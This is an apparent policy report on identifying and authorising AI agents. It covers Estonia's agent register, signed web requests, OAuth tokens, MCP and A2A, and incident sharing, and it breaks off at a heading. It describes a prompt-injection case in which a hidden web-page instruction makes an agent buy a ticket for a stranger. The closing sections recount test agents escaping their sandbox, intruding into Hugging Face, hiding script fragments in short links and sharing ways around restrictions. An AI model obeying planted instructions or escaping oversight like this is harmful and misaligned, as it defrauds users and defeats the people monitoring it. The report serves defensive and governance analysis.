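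Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that Estonia narrowed its plan for registering AI agents. The first plan would have let individuals and companies each register several agents. Under the draft, only individuals could register at first, with one agent each, and the government would see how that worked before going further. Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of comments calling the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous. No ministry approved the draft by the deadline.

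The cabinet approved a bill anyway on 12 November, as Teige (2026) reports in *Estonia’s Code for AI*. The bill would amend the Public Information Act so that people could register an "agent code". By mid-November Estonia had neither a law nor a working register, so there are no results to judge the idea by. The workshop design is at an even earlier stage, as a proposal that no government or company has committed to running.

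### How the two designs differ

| | Workshop design | Estonian plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the register | A third party, which could be a private company | The state |
| Who can register | Any principal | Individuals at first, with one agent each |
| What others learn by default | Nothing, or that a traceable pseudonym exists | That software is acting, under a code linked to a person |
| How someone finds the principal | From the profile if the agent permits it, or through due process after harm | Authorities check the shared register |
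| Copied and short-lived agents | The system should track them, by a method still to be worked out | In Ilves's account, they can all act through their owner's one machine identity |

The systems differ in what they reveal to others partly because they would first be used in different settings. An agent comparing hotel prices doesn't need to reveal who it is working for, but an agent filing a tax return has to reveal whose return it is, so a pseudonym would be useless there.

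Copies are a harder problem, because agents don't keep a stable identity as people do. Someone can clone an agent, fork it into versions that develop separately, or merge it with another. Hadfield and colleagues want a system that can follow an agent's ancestry and permissions whether it exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years. Suppose the traveller's agent starts 200 copies of itself, each of which checks one hotel and then shuts down. Each copy could inherit the link to the traveller, so nobody would need to check the traveller's passport 200 times. But the registry would have to record 200 agents for one trip, or trust the first agent to keep an accurate list.

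Ilves's design avoids this by identifying the owner's machine identity, not the individual agents. All 200 copies could act through one code, which is enough to find the responsible person. But the code doesn't show which copy obeyed a malicious instruction, and a hotel that blocks the code also blocks the other 199 copies. The October draft limits each person to one agent, but it isn't obvious whether an agent and its 200 copies count as one.

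The same confusion exists among the people who write internet standards. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026), Heather Flanagan describes a discussion at a meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of those standards. Flanagan writes that the field has not always clearly separated the identity of a piece of software from that of one running instance of it.

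Merged agents are a problem for both designs. If two companies merge their purchasing agents, the new agent has two principals, and the register must record which of them authorised each order. Blycha and colleagues at least allow for multiple principals by anchoring a system to "one or more" legal persons.

### Agents that never register

Fraudsters have little reason to join a register that could expose them, so it affects them only where someone turns unregistered agents away. The hotel in the earlier ID example would lose honest customers if it did this before most agents had IDs. Banks are better placed to refuse unregistered agents, because they already check the identity of human customers and people expect it. That favours starting with the riskier activities on Hadfield and colleagues' list and leaving hotel bookings for later. Blycha and colleagues would go further and have organisations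 admit only registered agents.

Even universal registration would do little against an agent that breaks into computer systems. Hadfield and colleagues cite the Hugging Face attack as a reason for agent IDs, but an agent breaking in wouldn't present its ID. Investigators would have a better chance of tracing the agent if the company renting out the computers had recorded who was behind it. This supports checking customers' identities when they rent AI chips, though such checks would miss agents running on private or stolen machines.

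Some agents might have no principal. Hadfield and colleagues consider the possibility of AI systems running themselves on poorly monitored machines, and Blycha and colleagues warn that unregistered, self-replicating agents could contribute to broad economic instability if governments respond too slowly. Since such an agent has no principal to name, a register can only help others recognise that it is unregistered and refuse to deal with it. But an agent shut out of banks could turn to cryptocurrencies, which Hadfield and colleagues describe as lacking an identity layer.

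### False names and careless registries

A register can also identify the wrong person. The fraudster in Lisbon might have registered with someone else's passport, or copied the login keys of an honest traveller's agent. The court order would then lead the hotel to another victim. Or the fraudster might have paid a student €50 to register the agent and hand it over. The name would be genuine, but the student couldn't repay €4,800 and might know nothing about who placed the order.

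Copying one of Estonia's public codes achieves nothing, so the weak point is the keys. A person types a PIN to sign a document, but an agent that works overnight has to prove its identity while its owner is asleep. Arne Ansper of Cybernetica told Estonia's public broadcaster, in remarks that Daily Baltic relayed, that an agent would not become secure just by being on a register. Ansper wanted agents to log in and sign as securely as people do with the national ID card, and warned that giving agents broad authority without that protection could lower the overall level of security. Narrow mandates limit the damage from stolen keys, because a thief who steals the keys of an agent with a €600 limit can spend at most €600.

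Estonia's limit of one agent per person looks clumsy for dealing with copies, but it helps against rented identities. Under the limit, a fraudster who wants thousands of registered agents has to pay thousands of students to register them, instead of just one. But the limit also prevents an honest person from keeping one agent for work and another for medical appointments.

Identity binding is a weakest-link good, so careless checks at one registry hurt everyone. Registries that earn a fee for each agent may compete to check quickly. The profile in the workshop design describes the agent and its principal, but a hotel would also need to know how carefully the registry had checked them. Otherwise a PPID backed by a passport and a face-to-face interview looks the same as one backed by an email address. A state monopoly removes this competition within one country, but a Lisbon hotel that receives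 agents from forty countries still has to decide which countries' registers to trust.

### Central records and proof of being human

A breach at a registry would be worse than a breach at a single hotel. A thief who stole the table linking PPIDs to principals could identify the principal behind every agent listed, even in old booking records that hotels had kept because they seemed anonymous. Escrow reduces the danger if the registry and the escrow holder keep separate parts of each link, so that a thief has to break into both. Deleting old links also helps, but the hotel in Lisbon didn't learn of the fraud for three weeks, and a registry that had deleted the link by then couldn't have helped it identify the principal.

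Insiders can also misuse records that they have permission to see. Estonia's data tracker partly addresses this by showing people which state bodies have looked at their data in 22 databases. Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026) reports that the government has approved a separate bill to extend the tracker to about 300, and that the responsible minister credits it with helping to uncover several cases of misuse and a cyberattack. Under the bill, people under surveillance would learn of it only once the proceedings had ended. A register of agents could also show people who has looked at their data.

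Registers may burden people who don't use agents at all. If a website treats agents more strictly than humans, operators will pass their agents off as humans, and the website will respond by asking everyone to prove they are human. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge this problem. These checks would be hardest on people without the right documents or devices, and on people with disabilities whose assistive software behaves somewhat like an agent.

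Estonia's minister for the economy, Liina Vahtras, says the agent code helps people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. But the code is voluntary, so its absence doesn't show that a person is acting. An agent using its owner's ordinary login still looks like a person to the tax office. The plan depends on people preferring to give agents limited access, which seems plausible for a bank account but less so for a newsletter subscription.

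### The privacy objection and the replies to it

Flanagan worries that identifiers could expose more than a user's name. Someone who watches a person browse learns which airline websites they visited, but someone who sees the instructions behind an agent's search might learn that the person has a medical condition, has a limited budget, and wants to reach a job interview without their employer finding out. No single company in the transaction needs all of that information, but somebody could combine it if an identifier lets companies link the agent's dealings to each other and to its user.

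The objection is strongest for people who can't easily do without an agent. Flanagan mentions people who need help with websites because of a disability, and people managing an illness or looking for affordable housing. If people can browse anonymously by hand but not through an agent, those who depend on agents give up the most privacy. Flanagan also points out that an agent that compares prices and never sees an advertisement threatens some business models, so a website might ask for an agent's identity in order to treat it worse.

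Pseudonyms solve part of this privacy problem. If the airline and the hotel see different identifiers, they can't link the traveller's bookings through the agent, though they can still link them through a name, card number or email address, which both usually need. The registry has a record of whose agent it is, and could also learn where the agent has been each time a hotel asks it to confirm a PPID. The agent could instead carry a signed proof that the hotel checks without contacting the registry. Ilves's persistent machine identity gives less protection, because every service that saw the same 9-code could match its records with the others'. That adds little risk at the tax office, which already knows who the taxpayer is, but much more if hotels and shops start asking for the code.

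Tiered checks help only if companies choose a low tier. The workshop design lets agents control who may query their profiles, but a hotel can refuse any agent that doesn't open its profile, and a traveller who needs a room will probably open it. The profile may also include the agent's intent, which is close to the information Flanagan worries about. A better starting point is Flanagan's suggestion that a service can often confirm an agent's authority to act without knowing who granted it. For the Lisbon booking, the hotel could check that someone had approved spending up to €600 and that a registry could find that person if the payment failed.

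Hadfield and colleagues also say that data collection for IDs should generally be limited, with clear rules on who may use the data and for what. A registry can write such rules into its contracts, but it can't stop a legislature from later giving the police or the tax office wider access. Splitting the records, deleting them on a schedule and never collecting intent would protect people better, because a registry can't hand over records it doesn't have.

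## Proving an agent's identity and permissions to others

A registry can link an agent's identifier to a person, but identifiers are easy to copy. An airline that receives one with a booking request still doesn't know whether the right agent sent it or whether the person agreed to the purchase. The agent needs a secret it can use to prove its identity without revealing the secret itself, and the person needs a way to set limits on the agent that the airline can check.

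### Signing with a private key

In public-key cryptography, software generates a pair of related keys. The owner publishes one, the public key, and keeps the other, the private key, secret. The owner uses the private key to create a signature for a message. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

A toy version of RSA, one of several methods in use, shows how this is possible. The owner publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. To sign the message "2", the owner raises 2 to the power of 7, which gives 128, and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 29. That remainder is the signature. The airline raises 29 to the power of 3, which gives 24,389, and divides by 33. The remainder is 2, which matches the message. If someone had changed the message to "5" on the way, the check would have failed. Anyone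 could break this example, because 33 is easy to factor into 3 × 11 and the secret 7 can be calculated from those factors. Real RSA keys use numbers hundreds of digits long.

### Buying one flight for up to €400

Suppose a traveller asks a travel company's agent to buy a flight to Lisbon for up to €400. The easiest method is to give the agent the password to the traveller's airline account. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls this a common but bad habit. As with the Estonian shop owner's login, the agent then looks like the traveller and has all of the traveller's permissions.

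OAuth, the standard behind many "allow this app to access your account" screens, lets the traveller give the agent access without sharing a password. The agent sends the traveller to the airline's authorisation server. The traveller logs in there, sees what the agent is asking for and approves it. The server then issues the agent a token, a short file that the server has signed. For this trip, the token might contain the following:

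| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Holder | The travel company's agent |
| On behalf of | The traveller's airline account |
| Accepted by | This airline's booking system only |
| Permission | Buy one ticket to Lisbon for up to €400 |
| Expires | In 30 minutes |
| Tied to | The agent's public key |

Traditional OAuth permissions are fixed labels, such as "bookings", so they can't include a price. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, allows detailed permissions like the one in the table.

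The last row covers protection against token theft. Anyone who holds an ordinary "bearer" token can use it, and NIST notes that people often leave tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. Another extension, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, ties a token to a key, so a thief also needs the private key. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers.

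A token can't track what the agent spends. The agent could present it twice and buy two €300 seats, each under the limit, unless the airline records the first sale. If the traveller has approved the same agent at three airlines, each could sell it a ticket in good faith, and only the bank would see the total.

The agent now writes and signs the web request that will buy the seat. HTTP Message Signatures, a published Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard, covers how to sign parts of a web request. The IETF's Web Bot Auth group is working out how a website should find the right key to check the signature. The group's draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), proposes that the travel company publish its public keys on its own website and that each request include the address of those keys. Websites currently recognise bots mostly by a name in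 the request, which anyone can fake, or by network address, which is ambiguous when many companies rent machines from the same cloud provider.

The signature must cover the airline's domain name, so a signature made for one airline fails at another, but most of the request can stay unsigned. Meunier and Major warn that a signature with this minimum coverage is valid for any page and any content sent to the same site until it expires, and they recommend that it expire within 24 hours. Until then, someone who obtained the request could attach its signature to a different one, which would seem to come from the travel company. The agent can prevent this by also signing the page address and a digest of the request's contents. The draft makes the digest optional because most automated traffic only reads pages, but an airline selling tickets has good reason to require it.

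When the request arrives, the airline fetches the travel company's public keys, checks the signature and stores the keys for later requests. If it looks up stored keys by key number alone, a fraudster could impersonate the travel company. The fraudster would publish a key on their own site, use it once at the airline so that the airline stores it, then send a second request signed with the same key but giving the travel company's address. The airline would find the fraudster's key, accept the signature and blame the travel company for whatever the fraudster did next. The travel company couldn't detect this, because the airline never contacted its site. The draft therefore requires websites to store each key with the address it came from.

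The airline then checks that its own authorisation server signed the token, that the token hasn't expired, and that the permission covers a €362 ticket to Lisbon. Finally, it logs the address, the key, the token and its decision so that it can trace the sale if the traveller later disputes it.

From the signature, the airline learns only that someone with a key from a particular web address signed the message. According to Meunier and Major, the signature doesn't reveal who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. Permission comes from the token, and a legal name would have to come from a registry.

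The signature doesn't necessarily identify a single agent instance either, because the key belongs to the provider and many instances may share it. Meunier and Major advise against tying keys to individual people, because websites could use those keys to track them. Inside the travel company, a workload identity system can distinguish the instances. SPIFFE, the best-known framework of this kind, gives each running program its own cryptographic identity. The airline might therefore know only that the travel company's service bought the seat, while the company could look up which of its 5,000 instances made the purchase.

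These standards are at very different stages.

| Job | Standard | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Granting limited permission | OAuth 2.0 | Established, with version 2.1 in draft as of February |
| Expressing limits such as a price | Rich Authorization Requests | Available |
| Tying a token to a key | Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession | Available |
| Signing a web request | HTTP Message Signatures | Published |
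| Finding the signer's key | Web Bot Auth | Working-group draft, September 2026 |
| Identifying programs inside a company | SPIFFE | Available |
| Extending that across several systems | WIMSE | Emerging |
| Carrying limits along a chain of agents | Transaction Tokens | In development |

The Web Bot Auth working group has moved fairly quickly for a standards effort. IESG's *WG Action* (2025) announced the group on 23 October 2025, and within a year the group had adopted Meunier and Major's proposal as its own draft. The group intends the draft to become a full standard, but it can still change.

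### Protocols for using tools and other agents

In the flight purchase example, the agent could already use the airline's booking system. Without a common protocol, developers would have to write an adapter for every pairing of agent and service, so 20 agents and 50 services would need 1,000 adapters. A common protocol would reduce this to 70 implementations, one for each agent and service.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created, lets agents connect to tools and data. An airline could run an MCP server that lists a "search flights" tool and a "buy ticket" tool, with the information each one requires. An agent connects, reads the list and calls the tool it wants. MCP relies on OAuth for permissions.

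*Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the safeguards that MCP leaves to its users. A standard description of a "buy ticket" tool doesn't show whether the purchase is authorised, safe in context or in line with a company's rules. Community-built servers vary in quality, and their permission systems are inconsistent. Businesses have to isolate the servers, keep audit records and decide which actions need approval. MCP also lets a server ask the user for more information partway through a task. This is useful for choosing a seat, but a server could also use it to ask for a password. NIST notes that MCP's documentation warns against using this feature for sensitive information.

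Agent2Agent (A2A) covers cases where the other side is also an agent. Each agent publishes an Agent Card describing what it can do. The traveller's agent could read the card of a hotel's agent, ask it to arrange a late check-in, and receive updates until the task is finished, even if that takes hours. The hotel's agent doesn't have to reveal its instructions, tools or plan.

Businesses like this privacy because it lets them cooperate without exposing how their systems work. Xiong and colleagues point out that the same privacy makes it harder to find errors, verify behaviour and assign liability. They leave open how anyone could check Agent Cards at scale. A card that advertises secure handling of passport data is only a claim by the agent's provider, and delivering it correctly over A2A doesn't make it true.

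### Who governs the protocols

The companies that created MCP and A2A no longer have sole control of them. Xiong and colleagues describe both as part of a group of protocols centred on the Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic, Block and OpenAI founded in December 2025. That foundation belongs to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. A2A was already under the Linux Foundation when Raggett (2026) described it in January as a possible baseline for IETF work.

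Xiong and colleagues think the foundation matters more because it brings the protocols into a neutral institution early than because of how many members it has. Somebody has to decide which changes go into a new version and whether a product follows the protocol. If one agent company made those decisions, it could favour its own products. A foundation makes this harder, though a few large members could still dominate it if they held most of the votes or employed most of the engineers.

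The IETF is more open to individuals, and it has struggled to decide how much of this work to take on. *AI Protocols* (Jennings, Rosenberg and colleagues, March 2026) proposed standards for agents to call services, hold sessions, involve humans and use tokens with limited permissions. A session in Vienna on 23 July considered forming a working group. The news site Forkast reported that, in a show of hands, 154 participants supported creating the group and 51 opposed it, but only 38 supported its proposed initial scope and 124 opposed it. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) describe such counts as non-binding, since the IETF confirms consensus on its mailing lists. Most participants seem to have wanted the IETF involved without agreeing on what it should do.

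Other groups have designed identity schemes. AGNTCY's *Identity* describes verifiable credentials for agents and MCP servers. In April 2026 a group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, watched a demonstration of MCPI, a framework for agent identity and delegation, according to W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026).

Standards groups duplicate each other's work less than their number suggests. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, compared work at the two bodies and found less direct overlap than one might expect. For example, one IETF group is designing a way for publishers to state how AI systems may use their content, and leaves authenticating crawlers to Web Bot Auth. MCP and A2A also do different jobs. Identity seems the clearest case of real overlap, because AGNTCY, MCPI and Web Bot Auth all offer ways to recognise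 an agent. An airline may have to support several of them or turn away agents that use one it doesn't accept. That would slow adoption, as happens with any scheme below its tipping point.

### NIST's work on agents inside organisations

In February 2026 NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, list five areas of interest:

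- telling agents apart from humans
- controlling what each agent may do
- linking an agent to the user who delegated authority to it
- logging its actions
- tracking where its instructions and data came from

The last item is less familiar than the others. An agent might combine three harmless files into an answer that its user isn't allowed to see, such as a colleague's salary. Booth and colleagues ask how an access system should determine the sensitivity of the combined answer. Tracking sources could also help a system trust a command from a web page less than one from the user.

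NIST plans to produce a practice guide with working examples, which it would build in its laboratories from commercially available products. The possible examples are office assistants, agents that analyse security data and agents that write and deploy software. All of them work inside an organisation that controls both the agent and the systems it accesses. The initial project leaves out external agents from untrusted sources, such as the traveller's agent visiting the airline's website, though later versions might cover them.

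The proposal drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST has since begun a series of posts on the subject. The first, *Back to the Future*, warned against repeating old mistakes such as shared passwords and permanent keys. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October.

NIST's choice to start inside organisations is sensible, because an employer can require every agent on its network to have its own identity, while an airline can't require this of its customers. *Back to the Future* calls consumer agents the greater challenge, since a company may be unable to tell whether it is dealing with a person or an agent using that person's password. The FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for logging in without passwords, is in the early stages of exploring credentials that would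 link an agent to its user's identity. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

### How many agents identify themselves

shuji-bonji's *Agent Identity* cites a Linux Foundation announcement that more than 150 organisations supported A2A by April 2026. "Support" can mean anything from running the protocol in a live product to endorsing it in a press release, so the figure shows broad interest but not how often agents use A2A. It also doesn't cover signed web requests, which are a separate technology.

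Some agents sign their requests. Meunier and Major mention existing deployments that give the address of their keys in an older format, which websites may accept. They also observe that most web requests carry no signature, but those include requests from people using ordinary browsers, so the observation doesn't show what share of agents sign.

The share of agent requests that are signed is hard to measure, even for a company that sees a lot of traffic. The company can count only the agents it recognises, so it misses those that imitate human visitors, which are also the least likely to sign. Dividing signed requests by recognised agent requests therefore overstates the share. If 100 agents visit a site, 20 sign, and 40 pass as humans, the calculation gives 20 out of 60, or 33%, when the true share is 20%.

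In a March submission to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, described the identity infrastructure that agents depend on as "still maturing in its use and deployment". Users and agents expect detailed information that existing systems often can't provide. The foundation had already called for work on the problem in a paper edited by South (2025), which treated delegated authority and access control for large numbers of agents as unsolved.

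### A hijacked agent with valid credentials

Suppose a fare-comparison page contains a hidden instruction to buy a ticket for someone called M. Keller. The agent obeys, signing the request for the €390 ticket with the correct key and presenting a genuine token. Every check from the earlier purchase still succeeds, because the airline is checking the agent's identity and permissions, and the attacker has changed neither.

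If the traveller had issued a narrower token that specified the passenger's name and the travel date, the airline would have refused the sale. But the traveller has to know in advance what the agent will need. If the only suitable flight leaves a day later, the agent has to stop and ask. Booth and colleagues pose the open question of how to give an agent the least authority it needs when its actions aren't fully predictable.

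An agent that asks permission for every search and every form could train its user to approve requests without checking them, including fraudulent ones. NIST compares this to attacks in which criminals flood someone with login prompts until the person approves one to make them stop. AI companies are experimenting with "flight plans", in which the user approves a planned set of actions. That would reduce interruptions, though a user could still approve a long plan without reading it.

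Limits on a token also don't stop an agent from gaining access in other ways. NIST warns that an agent pursuing a goal may exploit a vulnerability or find forgotten credentials that give it more access. If the agent runs on the traveller's laptop under the traveller's account, it may be able to read saved passwords for other sites. A €400 limit at one airline then protects very little, so the traveller needs to run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer with access only to what the task requires.

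### Chains of agents

The traveller's agent might pass the job to a specialist fare-finder, which then asks a ticket seller to make the purchase. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a post from the access-control company Permit.io, argues that existing OAuth patterns can handle a single step from user to agent but tend to fail in chains like this. The ticket seller often sees the fare-finder's credentials but not what the traveller wanted or what limits they set.

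If the traveller's agent hands its own token to the fare-finder, the fare-finder gains all of that agent's authority, and the seller's log may name the wrong agent. If the fare-finder uses its own credentials instead, the record omits the traveller. A better system would issue a new token at each step, naming everyone involved so far and granting no more authority than the previous token did. Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, are meant to carry this information along the chain and reduce the authority as agents pass it on.

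Reducing authority at each step still doesn't control the total. Suppose the traveller's agent has a limit L of €400 and starts three sub-agents to look for seats at different airlines. It gives each a limit of €400, which doesn't exceed its own. Together they can spend €1,200. To prevent this, the separate limits have to satisfy

L₁ + L₂ + L₃ ≤ L

If the budget is split equally among the three sub-agents, each gets only about €133 and can't buy a €362 ticket. Alternatively, every seller could check a shared spending record before completing a sale, so that the first purchase uses up the budget for all three. A payment provider could keep this record more easily than the airlines, since it handles all the payments.

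Signatures can show some of what happened. Meunier and Major's draft allows a request to carry several, so the fare-finder could add a signature that covers the one from the traveller's agent. The second signature would be evidence that the first was present, but the draft states that it doesn't express delegation or consent. If the fare-finder has changed any part of the message that the first agent signed, it isn't allowed to cover the first signature with its own.

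A2A makes these chains easier to build but harder to follow, because each agent can hide its inner workings. The traveller's agent may never learn that the fare-finder brought in a ticket seller. Xiong and colleagues conclude that businesses will need better monitoring and audit records than the protocol currently guarantees.

### Gatekeepers and the open web

On the open web, anyone can write a program that reads public pages without asking permission. Signed requests could erode that freedom, because websites that come to expect signatures may refuse programs that lack them, including archive and research crawlers and a student's price-comparison script. A signature is also of little use to a website that doesn't know the signer's reputation, so websites may rely on lists of approved signers. Whoever maintains the most popular list could then decide which agents can use much of the web.

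Cloudflare is an obvious candidate for that position because so many websites already use its network. One of its employees also co-wrote the Web Bot Auth draft with a Google employee. The draft allows a company in this position to check signatures on a website's behalf, which saves the website effort but also makes it easy to accept the company's default settings. The agenda for the IETF's July 2025 meeting on the subject listed speakers from Cloudflare, SPIRL, the BBC, Vercel, Google and OpenAI to present use cases (IETF, 2025). Small agent developers and people who archive the web had no slot of their own.

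The draft's design partly addresses this concern. An agent's provider can publish a key on any website it controls, without registering with Cloudflare or anyone else, and any website can check the signature itself. Meunier and Major also write that a missing signature reveals nothing about the sender, and that their document gives websites no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently. They leave that decision to each website, as before.

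They also argue that the present system is hard on small developers. A company that wants websites to recognise its bot by network address may have to buy a dedicated block of addresses, which is expensive and takes specialist knowledge. The alternative is to arrange a shared secret with every site. A new agent company could instead publish a signing key in an afternoon, which would be an improvement for developers who want their agents to be recognised.

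Open signing does less for a developer who wants websites to accept its agent. The draft lets anyone switch to a new web address, so an agent with a bad record can return as a newcomer. Websites therefore have reason to distrust all newcomers, including honest ones, and to prefer names they already know. Open signing doesn't remove this advantage for established companies. A sentence in a technical standard also can't stop an airline from blocking unsigned traffic if it finds that most of its fraud comes from that traffic.

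The risk of gatekeeping therefore depends less on the signature format than on who sets the defaults for websites that don't write their own rules. A small hotel will probably use whatever its network company provides. The risk would be lower if the hotel could get its list of trusted agents from several competing providers, and if a rejected developer could find out who had blocked its agent and appeal. The draft doesn't cover any of this because how trust is built and shared is outside its scope. It also doesn't help agents that need anonymity. Meunier and Major write that such agents should use something else.

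## Sharing incident reports and monitoring data

An airline that has checked an agent's signature still can't tell whether the same agent misbehaved at five other airlines that morning. The agent's developer can log what the agent read and did, but may never learn what happened at the airline. The airline sees the agent's requests but not the instructions behind them. The owner of a stolen card sees a €390 charge and may not know that an agent was involved.

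Incident reports get these pieces to someone who can respond. Pooled monitoring data, such as weekly counts of blocked purchases, can show a pattern before anyone knows there is an incident to report.

### A failure too rare for one company to notice

Suppose an agent makes a certain error once in 2 million runs, and ten companies each review 200,000 runs a week. One case might be a fluke, but two in the same week would make someone look for a common cause. If cases occur independently, the chance of seeing at least two is

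P = 1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ)

where λ is the expected number of cases. A company on its own expects 0.1 cases a week, which gives it about a 0.5% chance of seeing two or more. The ten companies together expect one case, so their chance is about 26%.

Ten companies looking separately are much less effective. Two cases usually occur at different companies, each of which dismisses its own, and the chance that at least one company sees two in a given week is only about 4.6%. On average, a company working alone waits 20 weeks for its second case, compared with two weeks for the pool.

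The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every case and that all ten companies take part. If reviewers miss half the cases, or if five of the companies stay out, the pool's weekly chance falls from 26% to about 9%. The companies also have to describe the error the same way, or nobody will notice that "wrong passenger" at one and "unexpected purchase" at another are the same problem.

### From a report to a response

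The web page with the hidden instruction to buy a ticket for M. Keller could fool agents built by many different developers. A reporting system would deal with it in four steps.

1. **Collection.** The cardholder reports a date and an amount. The airline adds the key that signed the request, and the developer finds the transcript. Reports of near misses, such as an agent that read the instruction and ignored it, are useful too.
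2. **Filtering.** Staff merge duplicates, remove personal details, and put urgent cases first.
3. **Analysis.** Someone compares the reports and finds that all the agents had visited the same fare-comparison page.
4. **Response.** The system's operator warns airlines and developers, asks the site's owner to remove the text, and, in a serious case, asks for an emergency shut-off. It also tells the people who reported what happened, since they may not bother again if they hear nothing.

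Safety filters on commercial AI models can obstruct the analysis of an incident. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the company's attempt to study more than 17,000 recorded events from an intrusion. The company first sent the logs to commercial models, but their filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. It then switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. A shared analysis centre could arrange access to a suitable model in advance, which would help smaller victims most.

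### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

That intrusion is the best-documented example of how information about agents moves between organisations. OpenAI had been running cybersecurity tests on its models, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to keep them off the public internet. Some of the agents got out and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. The table draws on Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's technical report about the incident.

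| Date in 2026 | Who | What they noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team at OpenAI | Saw an agent using an improvised message board inside OpenAI's systems, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | OpenAI's security responders | Traced an alert to agents in a cybersecurity test, which the on-call staff advised didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security responders | Found, after an outage, that somebody had taken administrator-level control of an internal software store, and took it offline |
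| 6–7 July | OpenAI | Reported the software flaw to the store's maker, then resumed the tests |
| 16 July | Hugging Face | Announced that it had detected an intrusion by AI agents that week, without knowing which model was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | OpenAI | Received a new alert about its own systems and began stopping the tests |
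| 20 July | Both companies | Compared evidence and concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI | Told the public |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates OpenAI's first contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August. The one-day difference doesn't affect the order of events.

The companies linked the intrusion to OpenAI's agents almost by accident. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an account on an outside platform, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its intruder had taken them. Its investigators had also found the address of an internal OpenAI server and the same account on the outside platform. These matches were the main evidence, because the agents had left no identifier that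 anyone could look up in a registry.

OpenAI had been missing its own warnings for weeks, and it acknowledges that some signals could have triggered an earlier response. When staff dealt with the July outage, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents didn't realise that agents had been using a message board, or why that mattered. OpenAI also says that the monitoring it now uses, which reads models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. A channel between companies can't fix this kind of internal communication failure.

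### What outside researchers found

Outsiders kept finding traces of the agents' activity long after both companies had published their accounts. In September, three people at the start-up Parse learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use their product in June. While investigating, they found chains of shortened web links in which agents had stored pieces of computer scripts. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes how the three and several colleagues reassembled more than 80,000 scripts and other payloads from the period of the attack.

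The links had been public for over two months. Hugging Face knew that the agents had used link shorteners, but it didn't know about these links until the researchers reported them on 21 September. It replied that it already had the material they contained and had revoked the access keys in July. The late discovery therefore seems to have done little damage, but anyone could have read the keys before Hugging Face revoked them.

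CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) reports that researchers found OpenAI agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site for weaknesses nearly two months before the July attack. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, dated the takeover of two accounts to 13 May. OpenAI replied that its August report had disclosed an event from that day, in which an agent used one exposed credential to look for a file. The researchers thought the activity went further. The Chinese news agency Cailian Press (2026) reported that neither they nor OpenAI found that it was part of the July attack. There is no evidence that the probing led to a breach at the time. Wiedermann-Möller still thinks OpenAI could have prevented the July attack if it had noticed the activity in May.

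A separate group of agents left traces on other websites. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that agents posted 18,000 messages on a German wiki over six weeks, sharing test answers and ways around their restrictions. Fortune (2026) instead reports more than 15,000 edits over roughly two months. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, lists further sites, including a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher. Vanderbilt University's public statistics page showed agents requesting a single news address tens of thousands of times. Anyone looking at that page could have noticed the unusual requests, but could not have told who was behind them.

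Even the volunteers who hunt for these traces often can't tell who ran the agents. By 10 September they had linked likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, but had not traced most of the new ones to any company, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). OpenAI's staff also reportedly didn't know that their own AI had interfered with RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages, until an outside group, the Nightingale Collective, uncovered it. That account comes from two unnamed people cited by 李 in *OpenAI AI智能体5月就疑似“探测”Hugging Face*.

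### How many agents took part

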